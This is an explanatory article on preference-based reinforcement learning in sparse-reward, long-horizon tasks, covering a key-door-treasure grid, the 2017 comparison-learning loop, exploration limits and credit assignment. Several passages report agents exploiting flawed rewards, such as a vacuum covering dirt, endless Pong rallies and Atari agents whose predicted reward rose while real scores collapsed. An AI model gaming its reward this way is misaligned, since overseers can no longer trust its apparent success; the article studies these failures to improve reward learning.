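# Guiding exploration with human preferences between trajectories in sparse-reward, long-horizon reinforcement learning

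## Learning from comparisons of trajectories when rewards are sparse

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect a larger total. Somebody usually has to write the rule that produces the reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), an annotator, in the basic case a person, instead compares two recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The agent learns from many such choices.

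Learning from comparisons suits tasks whose aim is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula. Many of these tasks are also long, and the only reward anyone can state with confidence comes at the end. Comparisons can guide the agent along the way, but they only cover behaviour it has already produced.

### A grid with a single reward

*Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example of a sparse-reward task. An agent in a grid of 26 by 36 cells must pick up a key, use it to open a door, and then reach a treasure. The agent receives 200 points for reaching the treasure and no other reward. Each episode, or attempt, lasts at most 240 steps. The layout is a slightly modified version of one in *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019).

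At each step the agent is in some state, which here has to cover where it stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives a probability to every action available in that state. The sequence of states and actions over one episode is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory adds up its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

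The discount factor γ in the grid is 0.99, so a 200-point treasure contributes 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73 points, if reached after 100 steps, and about 27 points if reached after 200. The best policy therefore takes a short route. An episode's horizon is its number of steps.

A reward is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere. In a grid task that rewards only reaching the treasure, an agent that paces one corner for 240 steps has a return of zero, and so does an agent that fetches the key, opens the door and runs out of time on the way to the treasure. Anybody watching the two recordings would know which was better. Much of the case for using comparisons in such tasks is that they can capture differences that the returns don't reflect.

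Sparse rewards remain a problem after the first success. Guo and colleagues point out that each update to a policy network is small and changes its behaviour everywhere at once, so the network can lose a rare success unless the agent keeps repeating it.

### The trouble with a denser reward

The obvious remedy is to reward progress as well as success, and practitioners commonly do this. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) write in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that exactly matches a task's real aim is often sparse, for instance 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Agents learn poorly from such a reward, they add, so designers replace it with a denser one.

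The substitute is easy to get wrong. Suppose a designer gives the agent 5 points for every step it spends beside the door, because the door is a better place to be than a far corner. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. Counting from its arrival at the door, waiting there for 200 steps earns about 433, while the treasure can never be worth more than 200, so the agent will learn to wait. In an observation study of expert practitioners, Booth and colleagues found that the experts typically weighed how good each single state and action was, and so wrote rewards whose sums favoured the wrong behaviour. The experts also overfitted their reward functions.

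Rewarding each milestone only once removes the incentive to wait, but the agent can still get stuck in another way. Guo and colleagues describe an example from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where each key opens a single door. An agent with two keys can use them on nearby doors for small, quick rewards, which makes it unlikely to open the doors on the bottom floor that lead out of the level. In another key-door-treasure experiment, *Trajectory-Oriented Policy Optimization with Sparse Rewards* (2024) reports that agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, often settled on a policy that fetched the key and got no further.

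*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem more generally. A reward function often has to both define the goal and guide the agent to it, and these two purposes conflict. The agent may also earn reward in ways the designer didn't intend. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera sees no dirt can cover the dirt up. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a model of cancer treatment, ought to carry an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms cannot handle one, so the designer must pick an arbitrary finite number. When several aims compete, the designer must also decide how much each is worth relative to the others, without knowing the right trade-off.

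*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows how hard this is in practice. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, tuned the eight weights of the reward in Lunar Lander, a simple simulation of landing a spacecraft between two flags. They all saw pairs of clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and the return that their current weights gave to each clip. Five had no further help, and agents trained on their rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a score between −1 and 1 for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices, and their agents touched down on the pad in 63% of trials. The size of this gap is very uncertain because the groups were so small (the standard errors are close to 20 points each). But tuning was laborious in both groups,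 even for this simple task. Participants changed their weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it.

### The standard loop

PbRL usually fits a network directly to a set of comparisons, rather than having a person tune weights to match them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later methods follow. In the grid, its method would work as follows.

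1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy and stores the trajectories.
2. The algorithm cuts segments out of them, short stretches of states and actions, and chooses pairs worth an annotator's time. Christiano and colleagues train three reward models on different samples of the labels and choose the pairs on which the three disagree most.
3. The annotator watches each pair and marks the first as better, the second as better, or the two as equal. If the annotator cannot tell, the pair drops out.
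4. The algorithm fits the reward model, a network that gives a score to each state and action, so that the better segment tends to have the higher total.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using those scores where it would otherwise use rewards.
6. The new policy produces new behaviour, and the cycle starts again.

The 2017 system runs its three main processes (acting, labelling and fitting) in parallel, and they pass data to one another. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons come from an untrained policy that acts randomly, and the labelling rate then falls during training.

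The system depends on the sixth step. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited the missing part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which produced endless identical rallies. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows mathematically that a reward model can have a low error on its training data and still lead to a bad policy, because improving the policy changes which states the agent visits, and the model may be wrong about the new ones.

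### From a choice to a number

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a formula for turning the strengths of two competitors into the chance that one beats the other. Write σ¹ and σ² for two segments and r̂ for the reward model. The probability that the annotator prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

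If the scores in the first segment add up to 3 and those in the second to 1, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 20.09 / 22.80, or about 0.88. Totals of 10 and 8 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Adding a constant to the score of every step therefore doesn't change the predictions when the two segments are equally long. Since this makes the zero point of the scores arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues rescale them to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent learns from them.

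The reward model learns by reducing a cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the labels:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{i} \Big( y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i) \log (1-p_i) \Big)$$

Here p_i is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first segment of pair i. The label y_i is 1 if the annotator chose the first segment, 0 if the annotator chose the second, and one half for a tie. In the example, if the annotator chose the first segment, the comparison adds −log 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss. If the annotator chose the second, it adds about 2.13, and training then adjusts the scores so that the gap between the two totals narrows and the second total eventually exceeds the first.

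Annotators sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the predicted probability of 0.88 to about 0.84 and caps all predictions at 0.95, so one mistake on an easy pair cannot dominate the fit.

The formula uses only the total score of each segment, so a label comparing two 25-step segments gives information only about the difference between their totals. Many ways of distributing the score over the 50 steps would fit that label equally well.

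### What the annotator compares

Annotators can also compare two actions in the same state instead of two segments, such as going left or right at a junction in a grid. Learning from these comparisons is simple because the agent need only take the preferred action in each state. They are harder for the annotator, who, as Wirth and colleagues note, must already know how things will turn out in the long run. Still, comparisons at a single state suit some settings. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) considers a recommendation page that shows a user two items, where the user's pick is the label and the pair shown influences what the user does next.

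In a state comparison, the annotator would, for example, rank standing at the locked door with the key above standing at the start without it. This is somewhat easier because the annotator doesn't have to weigh individual actions, but they must still predict what would follow from each state. State comparisons also don't establish whether one visit to the best state is worth more than many visits to a slightly worse one, which matters for any long task.

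Annotators who compare whole trajectories can see the outcomes, so they don't have to predict them. Wirth and colleagues consider this the least demanding kind of comparison and the most widely used. It is harder for the algorithm, which has to work out which of up to 240 steps led to the preference.

Segments are a compromise, and their length matters. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. They found that longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame, and that annotators needed a while to understand even a short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to clip length. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories, for less than ten times the human effort.

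For a task like the grid, though, a short clip can leave out what matters most over the long horizon. The 2017 annotators for Atari were told to judge only what happens in the clip and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. Under that rule, an agent that crosses an empty room with the key ties with one that crosses it without the key. An annotator who sees the whole trajectory can tell them apart because it shows whether the agent picked up the key earlier.

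Segments also tend to start in different states, and the sources disagree about whether algorithms can handle this. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no algorithm they knew of could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states, because a preference might reflect a lucky start as much as good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues compared such segments anyway and reported that their method overcame the difficulty. Their results support this for the tasks they tried, where a second of good driving looks much the same wherever it begins.

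### How the policy changes

Step 5 of the loop uses three ideas that the methods in later sections modify. The first is the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. If the policy's average return from the locked door is 20, and opening the door leads to an average return of 50, opening it has an advantage of 30. Policy-gradient algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. While every episode in the grid returns zero, every true advantage is also zero, so the reward provides no signal for updating the policy.

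Advantages describe the old policy, and they become unreliable if the new one differs much from it. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore limits each step. It looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_k(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

where π_k is the current policy, A_k its advantage and d_k the distribution of states it visits. D_KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and δ is the size of the permitted step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets a similar effect more cheaply. It caps the benefit of changing an action's probability: with the setting of 0.3 that Wang and colleagues use in the grid, the update gains nothing by raising a good action above 1.3 times its old probability or pushing a bad one below 0.7 times.

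The state visitation distribution records how often a policy visits each state, with early visits counting for more:

$$d_{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

With γ at 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight. If a policy has reached the treasure only once, its state distribution therefore lies almost entirely near the start.

### The 2017 experiments and what came after

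Earlier systems had learned from comparisons, but only in small settings and often with hand-chosen features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were the first to make the approach work with deep networks on tasks as large as those ordinary reinforcement learning then handled. The agent never saw the true reward, which they used only to measure the result.

| Tasks | Human comparisons | Result |
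|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most; no better than the first level of Qbert |
| Hopper robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Half-Cheetah robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | Level for much of the episode |

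Annotators took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair, so the robotics and Atari runs each required between half an hour and five hours of human time. For Atari, the paper estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The backflip is perhaps the most informative result, because nobody had a reward function for it.

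The results with human labels are tentative because each curve comes from a single run, and one of the authors labelled two of the eight robotics tasks. The authors also compared human labels with labels from a scripted teacher, a program that picks whichever segment earned more true reward. On most robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the scripted ones. On one task, a four-legged walker, they did clearly better.

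Most of these tasks did not have sparse rewards. The robotics rewards depended on distances, positions and speeds, which vary at every step, and *Montezuma's Revenge* was not among the seven games. The closest to a sparse-reward test was Enduro, a driving game in which random play rarely passes another car. The standard algorithm did poorly on it, and so did the method when the scripted teacher supplied the labels. With human labels, the agent did better than the standard algorithm trained on the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. Human labels would ideally give the same advantage in the grid, but in Enduro even a clumsy driver makes some visible progress, so a person can tell which of two clumsy attempts is better.

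The core of the method has changed little. Muslimani and colleagues judge that most PbRL methods still follow the 2017 framework and add techniques to reduce labelling or improve the policy. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the same Bradley-Terry formula and loss in *SENIOR*, a method for robot manipulation. They improve the choice of pairs to label by selecting segments in which the robot visibly moves, and moves in different directions, so that a person can tell them apart. For their simulated tasks, they also use a scripted teacher in place of people, which is now common practice. This makes experiments quick, but the labels come from a reward function that somebody still had to write.

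Muslimani and colleagues replace the cross-entropy loss with a smooth version of their agreement score, which limits how much one badly wrong prediction can add to the loss. On Lunar Lander and two robotics tasks, the new loss matched or beat cross-entropy.

A larger shift is towards offline methods, which learn from preferences over a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. *SPLC* (2026), on robots that move through crowds, attributes the interest in these methods to the expense of asking people for labels throughout training. It goes further and generates the labels automatically from written criteria. Offline learning can be reconciled with the 2017 finding that early labels alone work badly if the recorded behaviour is already varied and good, since the early labels of 2017 described an agent that could do almost nothing. In a sparse-reward task, however, recordings that reach the reward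 are missing at the outset.

Some recent work also uses the task's own reward, which Christiano and colleagues deliberately hid. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has annotators label which robot trajectory they prefer and why, learns a reward from both the preferences and the reasons, and combines it with the task reward when training the policy. That combination makes good sense for the grid. The 200 points for the treasure correctly state the goal, so there is no reason to discard them, and the comparisons are meant to help the agent during the 240 steps before it first collects them. Wang and colleagues also keep the sparse reward, but they drop the reward model and guide the policy directly with the preferred trajectories.

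## Why comparisons alone seldom produce deep exploration

Random search can take a very long time to find a sparse reward. Suppose a task lasts 20 steps and offers two actions at each step, only one of which keeps success possible. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ episodes, or about once in a million. After a million episodes, there is still a 39% chance that it has never succeeded. The grid with the key, the door and the treasure is easier because many routes lead to the key, but the agent must still do several unlikely things in one episode.

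Now suppose the agent can see after each action whether it was the right one, and repeats the right actions in later episodes. It learns at least one more correct action in each episode, so it knows the whole route after at most 20 episodes. Comparisons could in principle supply such feedback, but whether they do depends on what the annotator sees and judges, and on whether the policy keeps what it has learned.

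### What makes exploration deep

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar task on an N by N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold a treasure worth 1 point or a bomb worth −1 point. The agent can open the chest only if it moves right at every step, and each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. At first, the agent doesn't know which of its two actions moves it right in any given cell.

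They call exploration deep when it takes into account how an action affects later learning as well as what it reveals immediately. In the chest task, an agent that maximises its expected reward never opens the chest, because the treasure and the bomb cancel out and the trip carries a penalty. Mixing in random actions, which they call dithering, gets the agent there eventually, but the number of episodes grows as 2ᴺ, where N is the number of rows. With 50 rows, that is about 10¹⁵ episodes (the paper's "quintillion" is a thousand times too high). An agent that also values information, but only what the next step will reveal, gives up as soon as it knows which action means "right" in the first cell. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise has a reason to go right at every step, and finds out what the chest holds within N episodes.

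The agent also has to stick to its plan, as Osband, Blundell and colleagues showed in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). Their agent keeps several estimates of each action's value, picks one at the start of an episode, and follows it to the end. They tested it on chains of N states in which a modest, familiar reward competes with a larger, unknown one. Without deep exploration, they put the expected learning time at no less than 99 + 2ᴺ⁻¹¹ episodes, or about half a million for a chain of 30 states. Only the agent that kept one estimate for the whole episode coped well as the chains grew, while an otherwise identical agent that picked a new estimate at every step did not.

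### What a ranking of past behaviour leaves out

Comparisons cover only what the agent has already done, so by themselves they don't encourage it to visit unknown states. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) names this as one of two basic problems with learning from preferences (the other is that a person can convey only a few hundred bits per hour). Random exploration covers few states, so the recordings look alike and the annotator has little basis for preferring one over another.

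Even a large number of comparisons may contain no useful information if the annotator judges only by results. Ibarz and colleagues used up to 6,800 comparisons per game. If an annotator compared that many pairs of random episodes from the 20-step task, the chance of seeing at least one success would be about 1.3%. Without a success, every pair would be a tie between two failures. A reward model that gives every state the same score fits those ties perfectly but doesn't help the policy find the goal. Ibarz and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in the Atari games with sparse rewards, where many pairs were ties because neither clip contained any reward.

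A reward model can also be wrong about states that its labels didn't cover, and the agent may exploit the errors, as in the endless Pong rallies of 2017. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did much worse than the original ones in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the three games that the researchers had added because they are hard to explore. Their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed. Continued labelling fixed such errors in the original runs, but only after the agent had started to exploit them. Because these labels cover only states the agent has already reached, they cannot guide it to new ones.

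Wang and colleagues point out that most of the recorded steps lie near the start, so the few from new regions have little influence on the policy. In the 20-step task, only about one recorded step in 10,000 comes from an agent that has already made ten right choices in a row. An annotator shown a random segment of this data will almost never see the second half of the task, even though the agent reaches the halfway point about once in 1,000 episodes.

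### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Some comparisons do little to help the agent because its behaviour has changed since the compared trajectories were collected. Many recent PbRL systems build on PEBBLE, which stores the agent's past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE also draws its questions for the annotator from this store. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that many of these questions concern behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to produce, a problem they call query-policy misalignment. The answers may improve the reward model overall, but they do little to improve the current policy.

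In their simplest example, an agent has to cross a square from one corner area to the opposite corner, with eight comparisons in total between five-step segments. PEBBLE usually chose segments outside the region the policy was then visiting, whether it chose at random or by how much its reward models disagreed. The agent learned faster when the comparisons came from its most recent behaviour. The mismatch between the chosen segments and the policy's current behaviour may also explain why Ibarz and colleagues gained nothing from choosing pairs by disagreement.

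Their own method, QPA (query-policy alignment), changes PEBBLE in three ways:

- It picks the segments for comparison at random from the latest trajectories only, usually the last ten.
- It takes half of the data for estimating the value of actions from those recent trajectories and half from the whole store.
- It cuts each labelled pair of 50-step segments into 20 pairs of shorter snippets, which all keep the original label.

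The reasoning behind the first two changes is that errors matter most where the policy spends its time. If the learned reward is wrong by ε on average over the states and actions that the policy visits, and the value estimates add a further error of α, Hu and colleagues bound the total error in value by

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

With γ at 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step can grow to 1. The bound is intended as an intuition, and its proof assumes that the distribution of states stays the same from one step to the next. Even if that assumption holds, the bound covers only the states that the current policy visits, so it doesn't limit the error in a room the agent has never entered.

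With only 100 comparisons on a simulated two-legged walker, QPA reached an average return of 803, against 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for an agent trained on the true reward. Its lead was less clear in robot manipulation, where it opened a door in 84% of trials and PEBBLE in 80%, with large differences between the five runs. A scripted teacher supplied nearly all the labels, and the walking and running tasks have rewards that change at every step, so these results provide little evidence about sparse rewards.

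Hu and colleagues distinguish between exploring for better questions to ask and exploring for new states. When they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store of past experience, hoping to find segments with high rewards, performance fell. They leave the search for new states to soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that trains the policy. SAC gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions random, and their method, QPA, did worse without it. Varying actions randomly was enough for these tasks, but it is closer to dithering than to deep exploration.

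In a sparse-reward task, showing annotators only recent trajectories could do harm. If the agent picks up the key in one episode out of 100, there is only about a 10% chance that its last ten trajectories include a pickup. The annotator may need to see an older trajectory in which the agent picks up the key, even though the current policy rarely does so.

### Judging outcomes and judging progress

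The picture improves if the annotator can recognise partial success. Someone who judges outcomes compares what the agent achieved within each recording. Someone who judges progress also considers how well placed the agent is at the end. If a recording lasts T steps and V* is the return that the best possible policy could still collect from a given state, the two judgements compare different quantities:

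$$\text{outcome} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t \qquad\qquad \text{progress} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T V^*(s_T)$$

Two clips from the grid might both contain no reward, with one ending with the agent holding the key, 60 steps from the treasure, and the other ending with the agent in a far corner, 160 steps away. They tie on outcome, but the first is clearly better on progress, since V* is about 109 at the end of the first clip and 40 at the end of the second. The annotator doesn't need to calculate these numbers, but does need to know roughly how the task works, which may not be clear from the recordings.

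Judging progress can greatly reduce the number of episodes an agent needs. Suppose the key, the door and the treasure are three milestones, and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching each one from the one before. Without guidance, it must reach all three by chance in the same episode, which takes 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, episodes on average. If the annotator instead prefers the first trajectory that picks up the key, and the policy then picks up the key in every later episode, the agent needs about 100 more episodes to open the door and another 100 to find the treasure, for a total of about 300. More generally, k milestones that each have a chance p take about k/p episodes instead of 1/pᵏ.

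This calculation makes several generous assumptions. It assumes that the annotator sees the one episode in 100 that reached the milestone and recognises what happened in it. It also assumes that one preference is enough to make the policy repeat the success, although the label doesn't show which steps produced it, and that the agent has enough time after each milestone to try for the next. The table shows how the total changes when some of these assumptions fail.

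| What the annotator and the policy do | Episodes to the first treasure |
|---|---|
| Annotator recognises both the key and the door; policy keeps both | about 300 |
| As above, but the policy repeats each learned milestone only half the time | about 700 |
| Annotator recognises the key but not the open door | about 10,100 |
| Annotator recognises both but sees only 0.7% of the agent's steps | about 29,500 |
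| Annotator recognises only the treasure | 1,000,000 |

The figure of 0.7% comes from the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, in which the labelled clips covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps. At that rate, the agent has to reach each milestone about 150 times before a labelled clip shows it. The saving over random search is still large, and it disappears completely only in the last row, where the annotator cannot tell one failure from another.

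### When progress requires a detour

Comparisons can also make exploration worse. Suppose the key lies on the far side of the grid from the treasure, and the annotator prefers trajectories that end closer to the treasure. The agent will learn to go straight to the locked door and wait there. If this lowers its chance of picking up the key from 1% to 0.1%, the expected time to the first treasure rises from one million episodes to ten million.

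A scripted teacher makes the same mistake in the chest task, because it prefers whichever episode has the higher return. With 20 rows, an agent that goes right 15 times before going wrong has accumulated 0.0075 in penalties, while an agent that turns left immediately has accumulated none. The teacher prefers the second, so a reward model trained on its labels steers the agent away from the chest. A person who knew that the chest held treasure would choose the first. The teacher's labels are consistent with the true reward, but they reflect only returns, and failed attempts with fewer moves to the right have higher returns.

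How often this happens depends on the task. Osband and colleagues (2016) observe that in many Atari games, small rewards are always part of the best strategy, which may be why agents that explore by dithering do so well there. They add that such agents could not solve a game that gave a small reward for dying. Good results on the easier Atari games are therefore weak evidence that comparisons will work on tasks with detours.

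### *Montezuma's Revenge* with and without demonstrations

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues ran an early direct test of these problems. They used comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds to train agents on nine Atari games, and the agents could not see the game score. Some agents learned from comparisons alone, and others also had a few recordings of an expert player. In most runs, a scripted teacher chose the clip with the higher game score. The researchers ran each of these experiments three times.

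With comparisons alone, the agents made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*, and in *Hero* extra comparisons didn't help. Demonstrations changed this by taking the agent to parts of the game that it would not otherwise have found. The agent first learned to imitate the expert, and recordings of the expert stayed in its memory throughout training. In one version, the algorithm also generated 1,000 extra labels by pairing the agent's early clips with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. These labels trained the reward model on the parts of the game that the demonstrations reached.

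| Game | Expert's average score | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and the true game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Hero* | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |

Performance improved significantly with only 20% of the recorded demonstrations, typically one episode. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent still scored less than a tenth of what the expert did, but any agent that learned to copy only the first part of a long sequence would also score that low. Access to the true reward raised the agent's score only moderately.

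The failure without demonstrations is evidence against judging outcomes from short clips, but it leaves open whether comparisons of progress would have worked, because the scripted teacher gave no credit for a promising position. Ibarz and colleagues tried human annotators only alongside demonstrations, with one run per game. They expected people to have an advantage in games that are hard to explore, since people can encourage promising strategies, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* human labels led to clearly worse results than scripted ones.

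Part of the reason was ordinary error: the annotators mislabelled 5 to 10% of pairs, and this game proved unusually sensitive to mistakes. The annotators also tried to guide the agent, although their instructions were to judge only the visible outcome. They marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. They also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour because it kept earning a high predicted reward. These preferences rewarded the appearance of exploration, whereas the agent in the 300-episode calculation gains because each preferred trajectory leaves it better placed to reach the next milestone.

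The choice of learning algorithm also matters. The 2017 system failed at Enduro with scripted labels. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the algorithm that trained the policy, and their agent scored 1,600 with scripted labels and no demonstrations. Some of the apparent weakness of comparisons may therefore come from poor exploration by the learning algorithm.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) reports a navigation task in which QPA was still stuck in a poor region after 20 comparisons. This evidence is less direct, because the experiments limit the number of comparisons rather than the frequency of rewards.

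## Turning one comparison into credit for single steps

An annotator who picks the better of two trajectories gives the learner at most one bit of information. If each trajectory has 500 steps, the learner has to use that bit to score 1,000 steps, a problem called credit assignment. Even if only one of those steps mattered and every answer ruled out half of the remaining candidates, the learner would need about ten comparisons to find it. If any combination of steps could matter, it would need 1,000. In practice, networks need fewer because they give similar scores to similar states, but this doesn't remove the problem.

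### Three sets of scores for one label

In this example, an annotator compares two attempts at the grid task, shortened to four steps each. In the first, the agent leaves the start, picks up the key, crosses the hall and stands at the locked door. In the second, it leaves the start, spends two steps crossing the hall, and stands in a far corner. The annotator prefers the first. The reward model receives the agent's position and action as input, but not what the agent is carrying.

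| Scores (all other steps get 0) | Total, first attempt | Total, second attempt | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for picking up the key | 2 | 0 | Fetch the key |
| 2 for each step at the door | 2 | 0 | Go straight to the door and wait there |
| −2 for each step in the corner | 0 | −2 | Stay out of the corner |

All three put the first attempt 2 points ahead, so they fit the label equally well, but only the first of the three gets the agent any closer to the treasure.

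Training on this label doesn't favour the right credit for each step either. If P̂ is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, the gradient of the loss with respect to each step's score is −(1 − P̂) in the preferred attempt and +(1 − P̂) in the other. The first update therefore raises the score of every step in the preferred attempt and lowers the score of every step in the other by the same amount. The score for leaving the start doesn't change, because that step appears in both attempts. The score for crossing the hall falls, because that step appears once in the preferred attempt and twice in the other. The scores for the key and the door rise equally, even though the agent could have reached the door without the key.

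Another comparison could separate them, such as one between an agent that picks up the key and stops and an agent that walks to the door without it. Standard PbRL relies on many such comparisons, so that useful steps appear more often in preferred segments than in rejected ones. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that with too few labels, the choice among the reward functions that fit them becomes arbitrary.

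*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the problem is that only a segment's total score is checked during training, while the policy then learns from the unchecked scores of single steps. Its method avoids single-step scores. It computes one advantage for a whole recorded segment and trains the policy to imitate the segment's actions, with a weight that grows exponentially with that advantage. The method outperformed established ones on simulated robot tasks. However, every action in a segment gets the same weight, so picking up the key counts no more than a wasted step just after it.

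### The length of a segment

Comparing shorter segments narrows down which steps could deserve the credit. If an annotator prefers a 20-step clip in which the agent picks up the key, the reason for that preference lies within those 20 steps rather than anywhere in a whole trajectory. But a clip of the agent walking away from the treasure to fetch the key may look like a mistake, because it ends before the agent can use the key.

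Short segments also produce more labels for the same viewing time, as Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O*. Comparing two full trajectories from the grid takes 480 steps of footage and produces one label, while the same footage cut into 20-step segments makes 12 pairs and therefore 12 labels.

Assmus and colleagues also analyse what goes wrong at each extreme. They assume that the annotator adds up the rewards in a segment of L steps and then guesses what the agent would go on to earn if it kept behaving in the same way:

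$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\,\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

Here Q̂ is the guess, and any error in it is multiplied by γ^(L − 1) for a segment of L steps. With γ at 0.99, 91% of the error remains after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 14% after 200.

Long segments have a different problem. The algorithm reuses recordings from a slightly older policy and corrects for the difference by multiplying one probability ratio per step. If every ratio is 1.05, the product is about 2.7 over 20 steps but about 120,000 over 240, which would let a few recordings dominate the estimate. The algorithm clips the ratios to limit this. In a small experiment, results were worse when segments were too short or too long.

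This way of judging doesn't help much before the first success, though. An agent that never reaches the treasure earns nothing, so an annotator who correctly extrapolates its current behaviour should rate every segment at zero. The annotator has to judge progress towards the treasure instead.

Many experiments use segments of about 50 steps. In *S-EPOA* (2024), 50 steps came to 1.5 seconds of video. Verma and Metcalf found that their method performed about as well with 200 steps as with 50. However, their labels came from a scripted teacher, which could label segments without needing to guess what would happen next.

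### Learning which moments matter

The standard formula counts every step equally and scores it without regard to what came before. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) drop both assumptions in *Preference Transformer*. They replace the plain total in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted one:

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The reward r̂ₜ depends on all the steps of the segment up to time t, so the model can make the reward for standing at the door depend on whether the agent picked up the key earlier. The weight wₜ depends on the whole segment, including the steps after t.

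A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes a reward and a weight for each step. Its first part reads the segment in order and produces a summary at each step. A final layer turns each summary into a reward and compares the summaries with one another to produce weights that add up to 1. The preference comparisons train both parts together, without labels for single steps.

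The policy learns only from the rewards. At each step, the trained network takes a fixed number of recent steps as input and outputs r̂ₜ; the weights are used only to train it. A step with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the predicted preference, so the labels barely constrain its reward, but the policy still learns from that reward. The network's output also cannot reflect the key if the agent picked it up before the steps in the input.

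Kim and colleagues tested the method on fixed datasets, using labels they provided themselves. In four tasks where a four-legged robot must get through a maze, agents scored 49 on average, compared with 20 for the standard reward model and 59 for training on the true reward. A different network whose rewards also depended on history, but without weights, averaged 24. The larger mazes took 1,000 labels each, or one to two hours of human time. The gains were much smaller in robot manipulation (75 against 73). In one successful maze run, the weights peaked as the robot turned towards the goal, and in a failed run they peaked when it flipped over.

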